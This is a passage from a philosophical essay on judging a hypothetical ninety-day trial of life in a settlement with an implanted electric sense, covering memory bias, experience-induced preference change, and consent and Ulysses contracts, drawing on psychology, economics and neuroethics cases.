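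Which moments shape how people remember an experience also seems to depend on the experience. *Which Moments Matter* (2026) found that the worst moment and the end together best predicted travellers' satisfaction with a public transport journey. In *Effect of the trajectory of exertional breathlessness on symptom recall and anticipation*, a trial on breathlessness during exercise, the peak predicted what people remembered, and including the end did not improve the prediction. People may judge whole days more accurately. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* describes research in three national samples in which people largely ignored how a day ended, and their average mood, weighted by how long each activity lasted, best predicted how they rated it.

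*If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!* (Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to Ana's case. It analysed 131,575 reports of everyday well-being from 1,889 people. When they later looked back over the whole period, the peak and the end influenced their judgments more than they should have. The size of the effect depended on how general the question was, so Ana's doctors should probably ask about her work, her friendships and her evenings separately, as well as about the life as a whole.

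It is also unclear whether she will remember the trial as ending with her farewell dinner or with the operation that removes the sense. A lovely dinner could raise her verdict and a painful operation could lower it, but neither is part of living in the settlement. Her life at home has no ending for her to remember, so it is hard to compare with a ninety-day stay.

Judging an experience by its peak is sometimes reasonable. Kahneman and his colleagues had good reason to think their students chose badly, because the longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and more. They doubted that anyone offered a dry towel after sixty seconds would have preferred to keep a hand in the water. But a climber who is cold and frightened for most of a week may still reasonably think an hour on the summit made the week worth it. Ana might feel the same about one evening by the lake. She is making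 a mistake only if she has forgotten how many dull weeks came with it, so her doctors should remind her of them and ask whether she still thinks the evening was worth it.

### Ratings made during the trial

They can remind her only if somebody kept a record. A diary is useful, but Ana would choose when to write in it, and she would be more likely to write about the night she cried than about a slow Tuesday. Her phone could instead prompt her at several random times a day to record how she is feeling. The prompts should start some weeks before she leaves home, because otherwise there will be nothing to compare the settlement's 6.2 with.

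Ratings like these often differ from what people report later. *Comparing Continuous and Retrospective Emotion Ratings in Remote VR Study* (2024) asked people how pleasant virtual-reality videos were, during and after each video. In three of the four kinds of video, the two average ratings differed significantly, and the later ratings were more spread out. The two rating scales also looked different on the screen, but the researchers thought this probably didn't fully explain the difference.

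Giving the ratings doesn't seem to correct a person's memory, though. When Kahneman and his colleagues repeated the cold-water experiment without asking for ratings along the way, twenty-four of thirty-seven people chose the longer trial, almost the same proportion as before. This is reassuring because it suggests that rating doesn't distort memory, but it also means that the record will help only if Ana and her doctors look at it before she decides.

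The record has weaknesses too. Ana may use the scale differently in the two places. Once she has felt a friend's calm through her new sense, she may save her tens for that and give a 6 to an evening she would once have called an 8, even though it feels as good as ever. Answering questions can also spoil the experience. *A Methodological Review of Meditation Research* notes that asking people to report during deep meditation is too intrusive to be practical, and a buzzing phone might disrupt the settlement's silent evenings. An average of her moods also leaves out whatever else she values, such as whether the work was worth doing.

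### Photographs and other reminders

Reminders can bring back much that a person would not recall unaided. In *Decoding episodic autobiographical memory in naturalistic virtual reality*, people went through thirty events in a virtual environment. A month later they freely recalled about 54% of them but recognised 88%. In *Cognitive Intervention Targeting Autobiographical Memory Impairment in Patients With Schizophrenia*, people described an event in more detail when they were given pictures of it from a wearable camera and specific cues about it than when they were given only verbal prompts. The pictures and cues especially helped the patients, whose memories were otherwise less detailed than other people's.

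Ana could wear a camera that takes a picture every few minutes. The pictures should include the laundry and the rainy mornings, because an album of favourites would only strengthen her memory of the best moments.

A camera mostly records where Ana was and who was with her. *Mediated autobiographical remembering in the digital age* (2025) compared what people could say about a day from memory with what they could add from outside sources. For an important day, people remembered 1.41 feelings on average, while the outside sources added only 0.07 feelings and no thoughts. The sources added more about places, events and other people. A picture of Ana and her friend by the lake may remind her how she felt, but it doesn't record the feeling itself.

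Cues also can't bring back something she never stored. According to *Ayahuasca enhances the formation of hippocampal-dependent episodic memory*, people who took psilocybin or MDMA before learning something later recollected it less well, but tended to find it more familiar. If the electric sense had a similar effect, Ana could feel that she knew the settlement well but remember few details.

### Asking again later

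Ana's doctors already have a reason to repeat their questions after a few months, since her first weeks at home may seem dull by contrast. Her mood is another reason. *Output order effects in autobiographical memory in old age* explains that people tend to recall memories that match how they feel at the time, so if Ana judges her stay on a miserable day, she may draw on the miserable parts of it. Asking her on several different days would even this out somewhat.

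It is less certain whether waiting weakens the influence of peaks and ends. The report on Chinese medicine clinics cited for the research on whole days also describes a study in which the peak and the end predicted people's judgments after a short interval but less well after a longer one. The change came somewhere between three and seven weeks. However, colonoscopy patients' judgments still followed the worst and last moments a month later. *How we remember the emotional intensity of past musical experiences* reports that the delay also made no difference in Barbara Fredrickson and Kahneman's study of short films.

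Even if the pull weakens, Ana may not become more accurate. In the study where it weakened, people relied increasingly on general knowledge about the event instead of details. After six months, she might judge the settlement by her beliefs about quiet villages and close-knit neighbours. Her doctors should therefore get a detailed account in her first week home, when she remembers most, and add later verdicts to it rather than replace it.

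### Going back

The only remedy that restores the original state is to give Ana the sense again and send her back for a while. Of all the reminders that can help someone recover a lost memory, the most effective is to bring back the drug state in which it formed, according to *Memory Integration as a Challenge to the Consolidation/Reconsolidation Hypothesis*. Ana's doctors could also use a second visit to find out how much her state affects her memory:

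1. At home, some months after the trial, Ana describes ten ordinary days in the settlement, chosen at random from her diary.
2. The doctors restore the sense, she returns to the settlement for a week, and she describes ten other days chosen in the same way.
3. Someone who doesn't know where she gave each description checks both sets against the diary and the photographs.
4. Ana also describes ten of her Thursdays at choir in each place, so that the doctors can see whether memories of home suffer in the settlement too.

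If she remembers the settlement better while she is there and the choir better while she is at home, her state is affecting her memory, and the doctors should give less weight to a comparison she makes in only one place. A small effect would be hard to see with one participant, so they would do better to test several people and vary where each person starts.

Ana's memories need checking even if they feel vivid. *Psychedelics and autobiographical memory* reports that people often describe reliving their past intensely on psychedelics, but that very few studies have measured how well they recall it. In one small study, psilocybin made happy memories feel more vivid and more emotional. *Questioning the recovery of dissociated traumatic memories under psilocybin* argues that clinicians shouldn't confirm or dismiss traumatic memories recovered under the drug without outside evidence. The diary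 can provide that evidence for what Ana did and said, but not for how the sense felt, unless she managed to put it into words at the time.

A second visit also differs from the first. The sense is no longer new, her friends greet her as someone who once left, and she may be happier or lonelier for reasons unrelated to the original ninety days. She will form new memories, with their own best evening and last day, and when she goes home she will have to recall those without the sense too.

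## How the trial can change the values used to judge it

Suppose Ana remembers the settlement accurately and still prefers the life there. She may have discovered something good about it, or ninety days there may have changed what she wants from life. If living in the settlement makes people approve of it, her approval may show only that the ninety days changed her.

### When a way of living produces its own approval

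Yudkowsky uses heroin as an example. If he became addicted, he would be sure that taking heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want an AI to treat that future enthusiasm as a reason to give him heroin now. Although the addict has experienced both lives, his approval is poor evidence because heroin would have produced it however badly his life was going.

Approval supports the AI's claim only if people are more likely to approve of a better life than of a worse one. Suppose Ana's sister initially thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the settlement is better for people like Ana. She expects 90% of participants to approve of it if it is better, and 30% if it isn't. Ana's approval is then three times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43%. But if living there would make 90% of people approve in either case, her sister should stay at 20%,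 however enthusiastic Ana is.

Ana's values will probably change somewhat even without the electric sense. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, cites evidence that emigrants' values tend to shift partway towards those of their new country. Ana's might shift towards the settlement's in the same way. But more than forty years at home have presumably shaped what she approves of too. If her doctors distrust only the preferences she formed in the settlement, they unfairly favour life at home.

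It would also be a mistake to discount every change of mind. Suppose Ana dreaded singing in public until she was thirty, when a colleague took her to a choir rehearsal, and she came to love the choir by singing in it. If her doctors ignored every preference that an experience had produced, they would have to ignore that one, and nobody could ever learn from experience that they had been missing something. A trial would also be pointless, because the doctors could accept only the verdict Ana gave before it began.

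The philosopher Jane Friedman offers a way to avoid both errors. In *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), she compares two people whose beliefs are equally coherent. One followed the evidence, and the other got her coherent beliefs by luck when a rock hit her on the head. Most of us think the first is more rational, because it matters how people come by their beliefs and what sustains them. Friedman finds it plausible that the same is true of preferences, although she points out that standard decision theory takes preferences as given, regardless of where they came from.

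Heroin changes preferences much as the rock changes beliefs. If Ana came to value the settlement because she saw lonely people there get help sooner, the change would be more like following evidence. In practice, it would probably have several causes, including the help, the pleasant company and her gratitude to whoever taught her to use the sense.

Yudkowsky suggests judging future experiences by a person's present values, including their views about gaining new desires and having them satisfied. Ana might welcome a new taste in music but not a craving, so this standard deals with the heroin case. But she may have no view about desires she can't yet imagine, and her present values could be too narrow for her to recognise an improvement.

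### Lives that people endorse once they have them

Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein found a similar problem in public policy. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". A government applies this test by asking whether people would be glad of the nudge afterwards if they had all the relevant evidence, time to think and no irrational biases.

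The test works well when people already know what they want. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) gives the examples of nudges that help people get something they prefer and nudges that help with self-control. The test works less well when people would be content with either of two outcomes, or when the nudge creates the preference that they later use to judge it.

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, argue that with life-changing experiences, a person would often be happy with her choice whichever way she went, so her later judgment can't show which choice was better. Ana might be glad she had kept her marriage and her choir if she stayed at home, and just as glad she had gone if she moved to the settlement permanently. Paul and Sunstein think that looking directly at people's welfare might settle such cases, though they acknowledge serious questions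 about whether the goods involved can be compared.

The main objection to this proposal is that its hardest part depends on a measure of welfare that nobody has. Ana is in a trial because people don't know how good the settlement is for those who live in it. Still, two lives need not be equally good just because people would endorse each of them. Ana might be mildly content in one and delighted in the other, or one endorsement might be like the addict's.

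Relying on later approval also makes it too easy to justify changing people. Pettigrew imagines a man who prefers to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting, he forms a strong bond with the child, and he is now glad he was nudged. The nudge passes the test of later approval, but Pettigrew thinks it was illegitimate because the government went against the man's aims while knowing that they would change as a result.

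Pettigrew compares the test to what Harman calls "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. Like Harman's teenage mother, the man is glad because of an attachment he formed only after the choice, so his gladness doesn't show that the choice was right.

### Adding up what past, present and future selves value

An obvious repair is to ask people both before and after the change, and to accept it only if they favour it both times. Pettigrew shows that this can fail too. He adapts a case from the philosopher Krister Bykvist in which someone is choosing whether to become a parent, and puts numbers on how much he values each life:

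| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 120 | 128 |
| After becoming a parent | 8 | 12 |
| After staying child-free | 120 | 128 |

He prefers parenthood at every stage, so he would approve of it both before and after becoming a parent. But it would leave him with a life he values at only 12. Pettigrew thinks he would do better to remain child-free and put up with slight regret.

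Pettigrew's solution comes from his book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). He thinks that a person who makes a big decision is deciding on behalf of all her past, present and future selves. She should take the value that each self places on an outcome, multiply it by the weight she gives that self, and add up the results. Suppose that the man in the table gives three-quarters of the weight to his present self and one-quarter to his future self:

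- life as a parent: (3/4 × 128) + (1/4 × 12) = 99
- child-free life: (3/4 × 120) + (1/4 × 120) = 120

He should therefore remain child-free. The result is different for the man whom the government nudged into adopting. Before the adoption he values the child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would value parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood gets (3/4 × 8) + (1/4 × 128) = 38, compared with 12 for remaining child-free. On Pettigrew's revised test the nudge is legitimate after all, provided that, as a parent, he would give more weight to his new self than to his old one.

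People have some freedom in choosing the weights. Pettigrew thinks they should give at least some weight to every self whose values they don't find morally abhorrent. They may also owe more to a past self who made sacrifices for them, or to future selves whom the decision will affect most. They are allowed, but not required, to give less weight to a future self in whom they hardly recognise themselves.

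The second calculation shows that an enthusiastic future self can decide the result even with very little weight. If *w* is the weight of the future self, parenthood wins whenever 8(1 − *w*) + 128*w* is more than 12, that is, when *w* is more than 1/30. A future addict might be as enthusiastic as that parent. His values may be sad without being morally abhorrent, so Pettigrew's rule seems to give them some weight. Ana could give the addict very little weight because she doesn't recognise herself in him, but self-recognition is a poor guide to whether a future self's values have been corrupted. She might recognise herself more in a slightly brainwashed Ana than in a much wiser one. To exclude the addict reliably, Pettigrew would have to let the weights depend on how each self came to have its values.

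The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two other objections from Paul. One is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves like other people, whose interests she has to balance against her own, when they are supposed to be her. The other is that the method needs the new parent's 128 and the earlier man's 12 to be on a common scale, and research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult. Pettigrew has proposed a way of matching the scales, but whether any such method works is still unsettled.

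Some people would also refuse to give a changed self any say. The encyclopedia retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune. He fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals, and tells his wife that if it does, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He would not want the rich man he might become to have even a quarter of the weight in deciding what to do with the money.

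Ana has to choose her own weights, but a trial can improve the numbers she multiplies by them. The man deciding whether to adopt has to guess how he will feel as a parent, whereas Ana will have daily ratings from the settlement and her own view once she is home again.

### Six weeks without Facebook

Field experiments can show how much temporarily changing the way people live alters what they value. Leaving Facebook is a good comparison because people can return just by logging in. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and his colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They spent more time with family and friends and watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported slightly better well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations. They also used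 Facebook less after the four weeks ended.

The researchers asked people how much they would need to be paid to stay off Facebook for a further period. Those who had just spent four weeks without it asked for less than those who hadn't. In the terms of Ana's trial, the people who had left Facebook were the returned selves, and they valued their old life less because they had spent time away from it.

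They may have learned something, having expected to miss Facebook and found that they didn't. But people who had lost the habit would name lower prices too, and so would people whose friends had got used to reaching them in other ways. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations by price alone, so they would also need to know people's reasons.

Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) describe a much larger experiment in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*. Before the 2020 election, they recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest $25 to stay off for just the first week. Everyone therefore knew the study was about leaving social media, so the six-week group was less likely to report feeling better just because they thought the researchers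 expected it. Ana's doctors could copy this by sending a comparison group to the settlement for one week.

Afterwards, people reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Those who had left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the comparison group, a small effect that would move someone from the middle of that group to just above 52% of it. By comparison, the average psychological intervention in one review improved people's emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Instagram had a smaller effect, 0.041, which was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

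These people had not changed their lives very much. They spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other apps on their phones. Their friends were still on the platforms. As Allcott and colleagues note, the results might be different if many users left together, which is how people would join Ana's settlement. The study also included only people who would leave for $25 a week, so those who valued their accounts most never took part.

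### Workers who would not go back for any money

Trials of a four-day working week change people's lives more. The sociologists Wen Fan and Juliet Schor and their colleagues followed 2,896 workers at 141 companies in six countries who worked shorter hours for six months without losing pay. Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier* reports that at the end the workers had less burnout, better mental health and more job satisfaction than two weeks before the start. More than 90% of the companies kept the arrangement.

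Autonomy's *The UK's four-day week pilot* covers a trial at 61 companies, 56 of which kept the shorter week when the trial ended. Average weekly hours fell from 38 to 34, but 15% of employees worked longer than before. Job satisfaction rose from 7.12 to 7.69 out of ten. Burnout fell for 71% of employees but rose for 22%.

Lewis, Stronge and colleagues report that 15% of employees in the British trial said no amount of money would persuade them to return to a five-day week. In a similar trial in North America and Ireland, 70% of workers said they would need a pay rise of between 10% and 50% to go back to a forty-hour week, according to the Saïd Business School.

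The second of these answers is a weaker endorsement than it sounds. Going from 32 hours a week to 40 means working 25% more, so someone who asks for 25% more pay is only asking for the same hourly rate. People also tend to want more money for giving up something they have than they would have paid to get it. To find out whether the trial changed how people valued a free day, the researchers would also have needed to question workers before it began, for example by asking what pay cut they would accept for a shorter week. It is harder to explain in this way why some workers said that no amount would be enough, but nobody was actually offering them money, so they gave up nothing by saying so.

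They all answered while still working the shorter week, so they judged it by the values they held during the trial. Three of the British companies paused the four-day week after the trial. It would be useful to ask their staff whether returning to five days was as unbearable as they had expected, or whether they got used to it again within a month.

The workers' enthusiasm doesn't seem to have been a passing reaction to something new. Fan and her colleagues found that well-being was still high twelve months after the start. Fortune (2024) reported that 89% of the companies in Britain still had a four-day week a year later, and Schor argued that this ruled out novelty as the explanation for the earlier results.

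Other explanations remain. The companies had volunteered, and there was no randomly chosen comparison group. The workers may also have exaggerated the benefits because they hoped to keep their extra day off. Ana would have the same incentive if she believed a good verdict would get her back into the settlement, so her doctors should tell her beforehand that her verdict won't affect whether she can return.

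### Personality and belief after psilocybin

A trial might also change Ana's general attitude to new things, which would affect her verdict without teaching her anything about the settlement. Psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, may do this. In 2011 Katherine MacLean, Matthew Johnson and Roland Griffiths reported that, after a high dose, healthy volunteers scored higher on openness, a personality trait that includes imagination, curiosity and a feeling for art. Those who had a mystical experience during the session still scored higher more than a year later.

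Other studies give less reason to think that psilocybin itself transforms people. In 2023 Brandon Weiss and his colleagues analysed a trial in which people with depression received either psilocybin or escitalopram, an ordinary antidepressant. Patients' personalities changed in both groups, with no significant difference between the groups. Recovering from depression could explain much of the change. Sandeep Nayak and his colleagues followed people who were planning to take a psychedelic. They found that people afterwards attributed more of a mind to other things, but that the experience didn't change whether they were atheists or believers.

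If Ana came home more open, she might look more kindly on any unfamiliar life. Her doctors could test this by asking, before and after the trial, how much she would like to live on the research ship that the AI also proposed, which she has never visited. If she has become as keen on the ship as on the settlement, the ninety days have probably made her more adventurous in general. If she has warmed only to the settlement, the cause is more likely to be something about the place itself.

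### How to tell learning from corruption

Ana's doctors can check whether her reasons make sense to someone with her old values. They can no longer ask the baseline self, but they can show her reasons to people who have signed up for the settlement and haven't gone yet. Ana might tell them that people there notice when a neighbour is lonely and call round the same evening. They could see why that would be good without having an electric sense, and a visitor could find out whether it is true. An addict, by contrast, can tell his family how good heroin feels, but he can't give them a reason they would accept for no longer caring about his children.

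Ana could fail this check without being corrupted. If only the new sense reveals the best thing about the settlement, she may be able to tell the others only "you would have to feel it". Her doctors should then treat her verdict as unexplained and rely more on other evidence.

They should also try to find out whether the trial would have led participants to approve of the new life whatever it was like. One way would be to build a second settlement with equally friendly neighbours, equally interesting work and the same farewell dinner. Participants there would receive an implant that gave them random sensations unrelated to anyone's electric field. Everyone would agree beforehand to be assigned to one of the two settlements at random.

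Suppose 80% of people who lived in the real settlement approved of it afterwards. If 75% of those who lived in the sham settlement also approved of theirs, the company and novelty would explain nearly all the enthusiasm. If only 25% did, the real sense would seem to matter a great deal.

Even that result would not prove that the sense makes life better. The real implant might release something pleasant in the brain that the sham one didn't. The doctors would have to test for that separately, or they would mistake a drug-like effect for the value of the sense. Some participants might also guess that their sensations were random, so the doctors should ask everyone which settlement they thought they were in.

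Whether Ana still prefers the settlement after her return is also useful evidence, though it can mislead in both directions. A preference that fades within a week probably came from the mood of her last few days there. But a preference may last only because the trial's effects on her have lasted. An addict can crave heroin long after he stops taking it, and the higher openness that MacLean and her colleagues measured lasted for more than a year. Ana might also stop wanting the settlement because she can no longer imagine the sense, without having changed her mind about its value. A lasting preference is the strongest evidence when her doctors have good reason to believe that her values and personality are back to what they were, and she still prefers the settlement.

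Varying the order of the lives, as in Sobel's ice cream test, provides another check. The organisers could send half the participants to the settlement and then to the research ship, and the other half to the ship first. Suppose that the results were as follows:

| | Prefer the settlement | Prefer the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement first, then ship | 20% | 80% |
| Ship first, then settlement | 80% | 20% |

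Most people here prefer whichever life they have just left. This could be because people come to approve of each life by living it, and the most recent one influences them most, but the more recent life might also just be easier to remember. If 70% preferred the settlement in both groups, neither would explain the result. Both places might still have changed people's values in the same direction, so that they now judged every life by how close it brought them to their neighbours. The order test can't detect such a change, but asking people for their reasons might.

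### When the three selves disagree

Ana could prefer either home or the settlement before the trial, during it and after she returns, which makes eight possible patterns. Her preference before the trial is only a prediction, because she has not yet tried the new life.

| Baseline self | Trial self | Returned self | What the pattern supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Settlement | Settlement | Ana probably learned something, provided that her old values have come back |
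| Home | Settlement | Home | Her approval may have depended on the sense or on values she had only while she was there |
| Home | Home | Settlement | Memory may be flattering the settlement, or home may have disappointed her |
| Home | Home | Home | The settlement is probably not better for her, unless ninety days was too short |
| Settlement | Settlement | Settlement | The life met her hopes, though she may have been determined to like it |
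| Settlement | Settlement | Home | She may have seen the value of home only after losing it for a while, or have forgotten what she liked about the settlement |
| Settlement | Home | Settlement | Her original hopes may have returned along with her original values, so her diary matters more than her memory |
| Settlement | Home | Home | She expected to like the life and found that she didn't, which is strong evidence against it |

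Ana's doctors shouldn't simply follow the majority of her three selves. Their judgments aren't independent, since the returned self relies on what the trial self experienced and shares most of her values with the baseline self. If Ana was eager to go and all three selves favour the settlement, that may be weaker evidence for it than if she was reluctant at first and changed her mind. Someone who changes her mind against her own expectations is less likely to have been looking for reasons to approve.

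The results are hardest to interpret when only the trial self favours the settlement. She might favour it so strongly that she refuses to come home. If she does come home and loses interest, she may have recovered from something like an addiction, in which case she was wrong to want the life there. Or she may have been able to appreciate that life only while she had the sense, just as a music lover who goes deaf may stop wanting music without having been wrong to want it.

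Ana can help her doctors tell these explanations apart while she is still in the settlement. On day eighty-nine, they could ask her to predict how she will feel in three months and why. Suppose she writes that she will stop missing the silent evenings once she can't feel her friends' calm, but will still wish people at home noticed each other's troubles sooner. If both predictions come true, her loss of interest is only weak evidence against the evenings, because she predicted it while she still loved them. Her wish about people at home is a value she has kept without the sense, and she can now ask whether it was worth acquiring.

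## When the participant does not want to come back

On the ninetieth day, Ana's doctors arrive to remove the electric sense, and she tells them she wants to keep it. She remembers signing an agreement to return to her old life. She can describe the operation, she knows her husband is expecting her, and she gives sensible reasons for wanting a different life. The doctors must decide whether the agreement entitles them to operate anyway.

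### The agreement and the refusal

Ana's earlier consent gives the doctors a fairly strong argument. She agreed to spend ninety days away from her marriage, and she would not have gone if she had thought she might never come back. Her husband accepted the plan on the same terms. If she stays, her baseline self will permanently lose a life she meant to leave for three months.

The trial also depends on her return. Suppose that 100 people take part, 40 refuse to leave, and 15 of the 60 who go home still prefer the settlement. Among those who returned, 25% favour it. If the organisers also count each refusal as a favourable verdict, the figure is 55%. But some or even all of the 40 might have changed their minds at home. The share of all 100 who would favour the settlement after returning could therefore be anything from 15% to 55%, so Ana's sister can learn very little from the result.

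The refusal may also be a symptom, like an addict's refusal to give up heroin. Her doctors have ways to tell whether she learned her new values or the settlement imposed them, but some of the best ways depend on what she thinks after she has gone home. The agreement protects her in case something has taken over her judgment and she can't tell.

Ana can answer that she is a competent adult refusing an operation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, medical ethicists roughly agree that doctors must ultimately defer to patients who are able to decide for themselves.

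Ana also knows more now than when she signed, and it seems odd to let her baseline self, who had never felt the sense, overrule her. The doctors could reply that her baseline self was only choosing how to judge the settlement, and didn't need an electric sense to see why a judge should go home first. That is a good reply, but she also agreed to a loss she couldn't imagine. *Consent in flux*, a paper on brain implants, points out that losing a device matters no more than replacing a faulty keyboard while the user treats it as a tool, but a device can also become part of how she experiences her own body. Ana signed before the doctors had added the sense, so it could not yet have become part of her in this way.

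### Ulysses contracts

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He stops his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them not to release him however much he begs. In a Ulysses contract, a person likewise asks others to overrule her later.

Psychiatrists and patients have discussed such contracts since the 1970s, mainly for severe illnesses that come in episodes. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* traces them to patients' experience of getting treatment too late. Someone who has run up debts in earlier manic episodes might instruct her clinicians, while she is well, to treat her at the first signs of the next one even if she refuses. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, adds that the patient draws up the directive with her treatment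 team and can't revoke it in the circumstances she wrote it for. Unlike German law, Dutch law explicitly provides for these directives.

The main difficulty is that the patient may still be able to decide for herself when early treatment begins. *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder* proposes that clinicians enforce a directive only once she has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. The directive helps them assess this, for example by describing how her thinking changes as she becomes ill. But many contracts go further. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder*, their supporters usually want clinicians to enforce them even though the patient will most likely still be legally competent.

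Ana would pass a test of capacity, so only the stricter kind of contract could hold her. She also has less reason to sign one than a psychiatric patient. Odysseus knew that the Sirens killed people, and someone with bipolar disorder may have lived through several episodes and regretted them. Ana has never been in the settlement, and nobody knows whether wanting to stay there would be a mistake. If she had gone once and been horrified afterward at how she had behaved, she would have much better grounds for binding herself before a second visit.

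### Parfit's Russian and the authority of earlier wishes

The young Russian socialist in Derek Parfit's story also binds his later self. He signs a document that will give his land to the peasants when he inherits it, and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks. In middle age he does ask, and she refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and thinks that only he could release her from it. Parfit approves. He thinks that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and intentions, which can weaken so much that we may speak of a different self.

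Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that this reasoning proves too much. If the older man is too different to release his wife from a promise she made to the younger one, then the younger man had no right to sign away the older man's inheritance, because one self can't commit another. If losing his ideals were like dying, his wife would also now be a widow. Twenty years have probably changed her too, so her promise may not bind her either.

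Ana's doctors face the same dilemma. If the trial self is a different self from the woman who signed, the woman who signed had no right to agree to an operation on the trial self. If they are the same self, Ana is changing her own mind. She may still have broken a promise, and perhaps she owes her husband an explanation and the organisers some money, but none of this gives them a right to operate on her.

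The debate about dementia has a similar result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical case in which a woman who values her intellect above everything asks doctors not to prolong her life if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has it, she no longer cares about her intellect and enjoys gardening and music. Ronald Dworkin thought that her earlier wishes should prevail. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying an afternoon, from critical interests, such as a sailor's interest in having his wooden boat preserved, which others can serve even after he dies. He considered the woman's interest in avoiding the indignity of dementia a critical interest, which she still has when she can no longer understand it.

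Rebecca Dresser replied that a decision made now can affect only the patient's present and future. Agnieszka Jaworska argued that a patient who still values things, such as her family, keeps her authority even if she is too confused to act on those values. Seana Shiffrin required even less and thought the ability to make choices was enough.

These philosophers disagree about how much a person must lose before her earlier wishes take precedence, but Ana can still reason, value things and run her own life, and she has an extra sense. Even on Dworkin's argument, therefore, the baseline self has no authority over her. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock let an earlier self control what becomes of a successor who is no longer a person, but they think such control would violate the successor's rights if she were still a person.

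One difference from the Alzheimer's case favours the doctors. The woman with Alzheimer's will never again care about her intellect, but Ana may soon care very much about her marriage. If the return brings back her baseline self's wishes, they are not simply in the past. However, the doctors would be creating the person who thanks them, and someone they had forced to stay might thank them too.

### The man with two settings

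*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with advanced Parkinson's disease whose doctors could switch him between two very different conditions. Three years earlier, surgeons had placed electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain that helps control movement. The stimulation eased his stiffness and slowness but had now made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgment came back, but he could no longer get out of bed, and they could find no setting in between.

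That left him to choose between living in a nursing home, with a clear mind but a severely disabled body, and living in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself reasonably well. The doctors considered him competent when he was not receiving stimulation, so they asked him then. He chose the stimulation and the psychiatric ward, and they arranged to have him legally committed there, as he wished.

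This is the closest medical case to a participant who returns from a trial and then decides to go back to the new way of living. The patient had lived in both conditions, and he chose between them while in the one where his doctors trusted his judgment. His choice doesn't clearly show that he wanted the mania, though, because the alternative was to be bedridden. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more like himself with the stimulation on. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this speculative because it is Kraemer's interpretation and not something the patient said.

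His doctors could override what he wanted while he was manic because he was not competent then. Ana is competent, so her doctors don't have that reason. They can still follow the same order, bringing her back first and letting her choose afterwards, but they would be forcing a competent person to come back, which his doctors did not have to do.

### The woman who missed her device

Rita Leggett had lived with epilepsy for most of her life. The New Yorker's *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* describes how, in November 2010, when she was forty-nine, a surgeon in Melbourne placed a strip of sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain. She was one of fifteen people testing a device made by the company NeuroVista. Over several months, computers learned the patterns that came before her seizures. A unit she carried then showed a red light about fifteen minutes before a seizure was due,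 which gave her time to take medication, and she stopped having seizures.

Leggett also came to feel like a different person. For *Embodiment and Estrangement* (2017), Gilbert, Cook and colleagues interviewed six of the participants, and four said the device had given them more confidence or control. One woman said it was like an alien at first, but then "it was me, it became me". Leggett told Gilbert much the same when he visited her.

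In 2013 NeuroVista ran out of money. Leggett and her husband tried to buy the device, but the company refused, partly because nobody would be left to adjust its settings or replace its batteries (Tubig and Gilbert, 2023, *The Trauma of Losing Your Own Identity Again*). She kept it as long as she could before surgeons removed it. Nobody offered her counselling. When the New Yorker's reporter visited in 2020, Leggett wept and said she missed the device. *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023), which draws on six years of interviews with one participant, reports lasting trauma after the removal and argues that it may have violated her rights.

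It is hard to tell how much of Leggett's grief was for a lost self and how much was for her safety, since she went back to having seizures without warning. Hannah Galvin, by contrast, who joined the same trial at twenty-two, was enormously relieved when her device was removed. It had detected as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day, most of which she had never noticed. The constant warnings made her feel that somebody else was inside her head, and she became depressed.

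Knowing the end date might make the loss easier. Tubig and Gilbert interviewed a paralysed man whose implant let him move his right arm and hand again. He had always known that it "wasn't a forever device". If he had believed it was permanent, he said, losing it would have been almost as traumatic as his spinal injury. He said this before the removal, so he may have underestimated how hard it would be. Ana has also known her date from the start, but she is refusing anyway.

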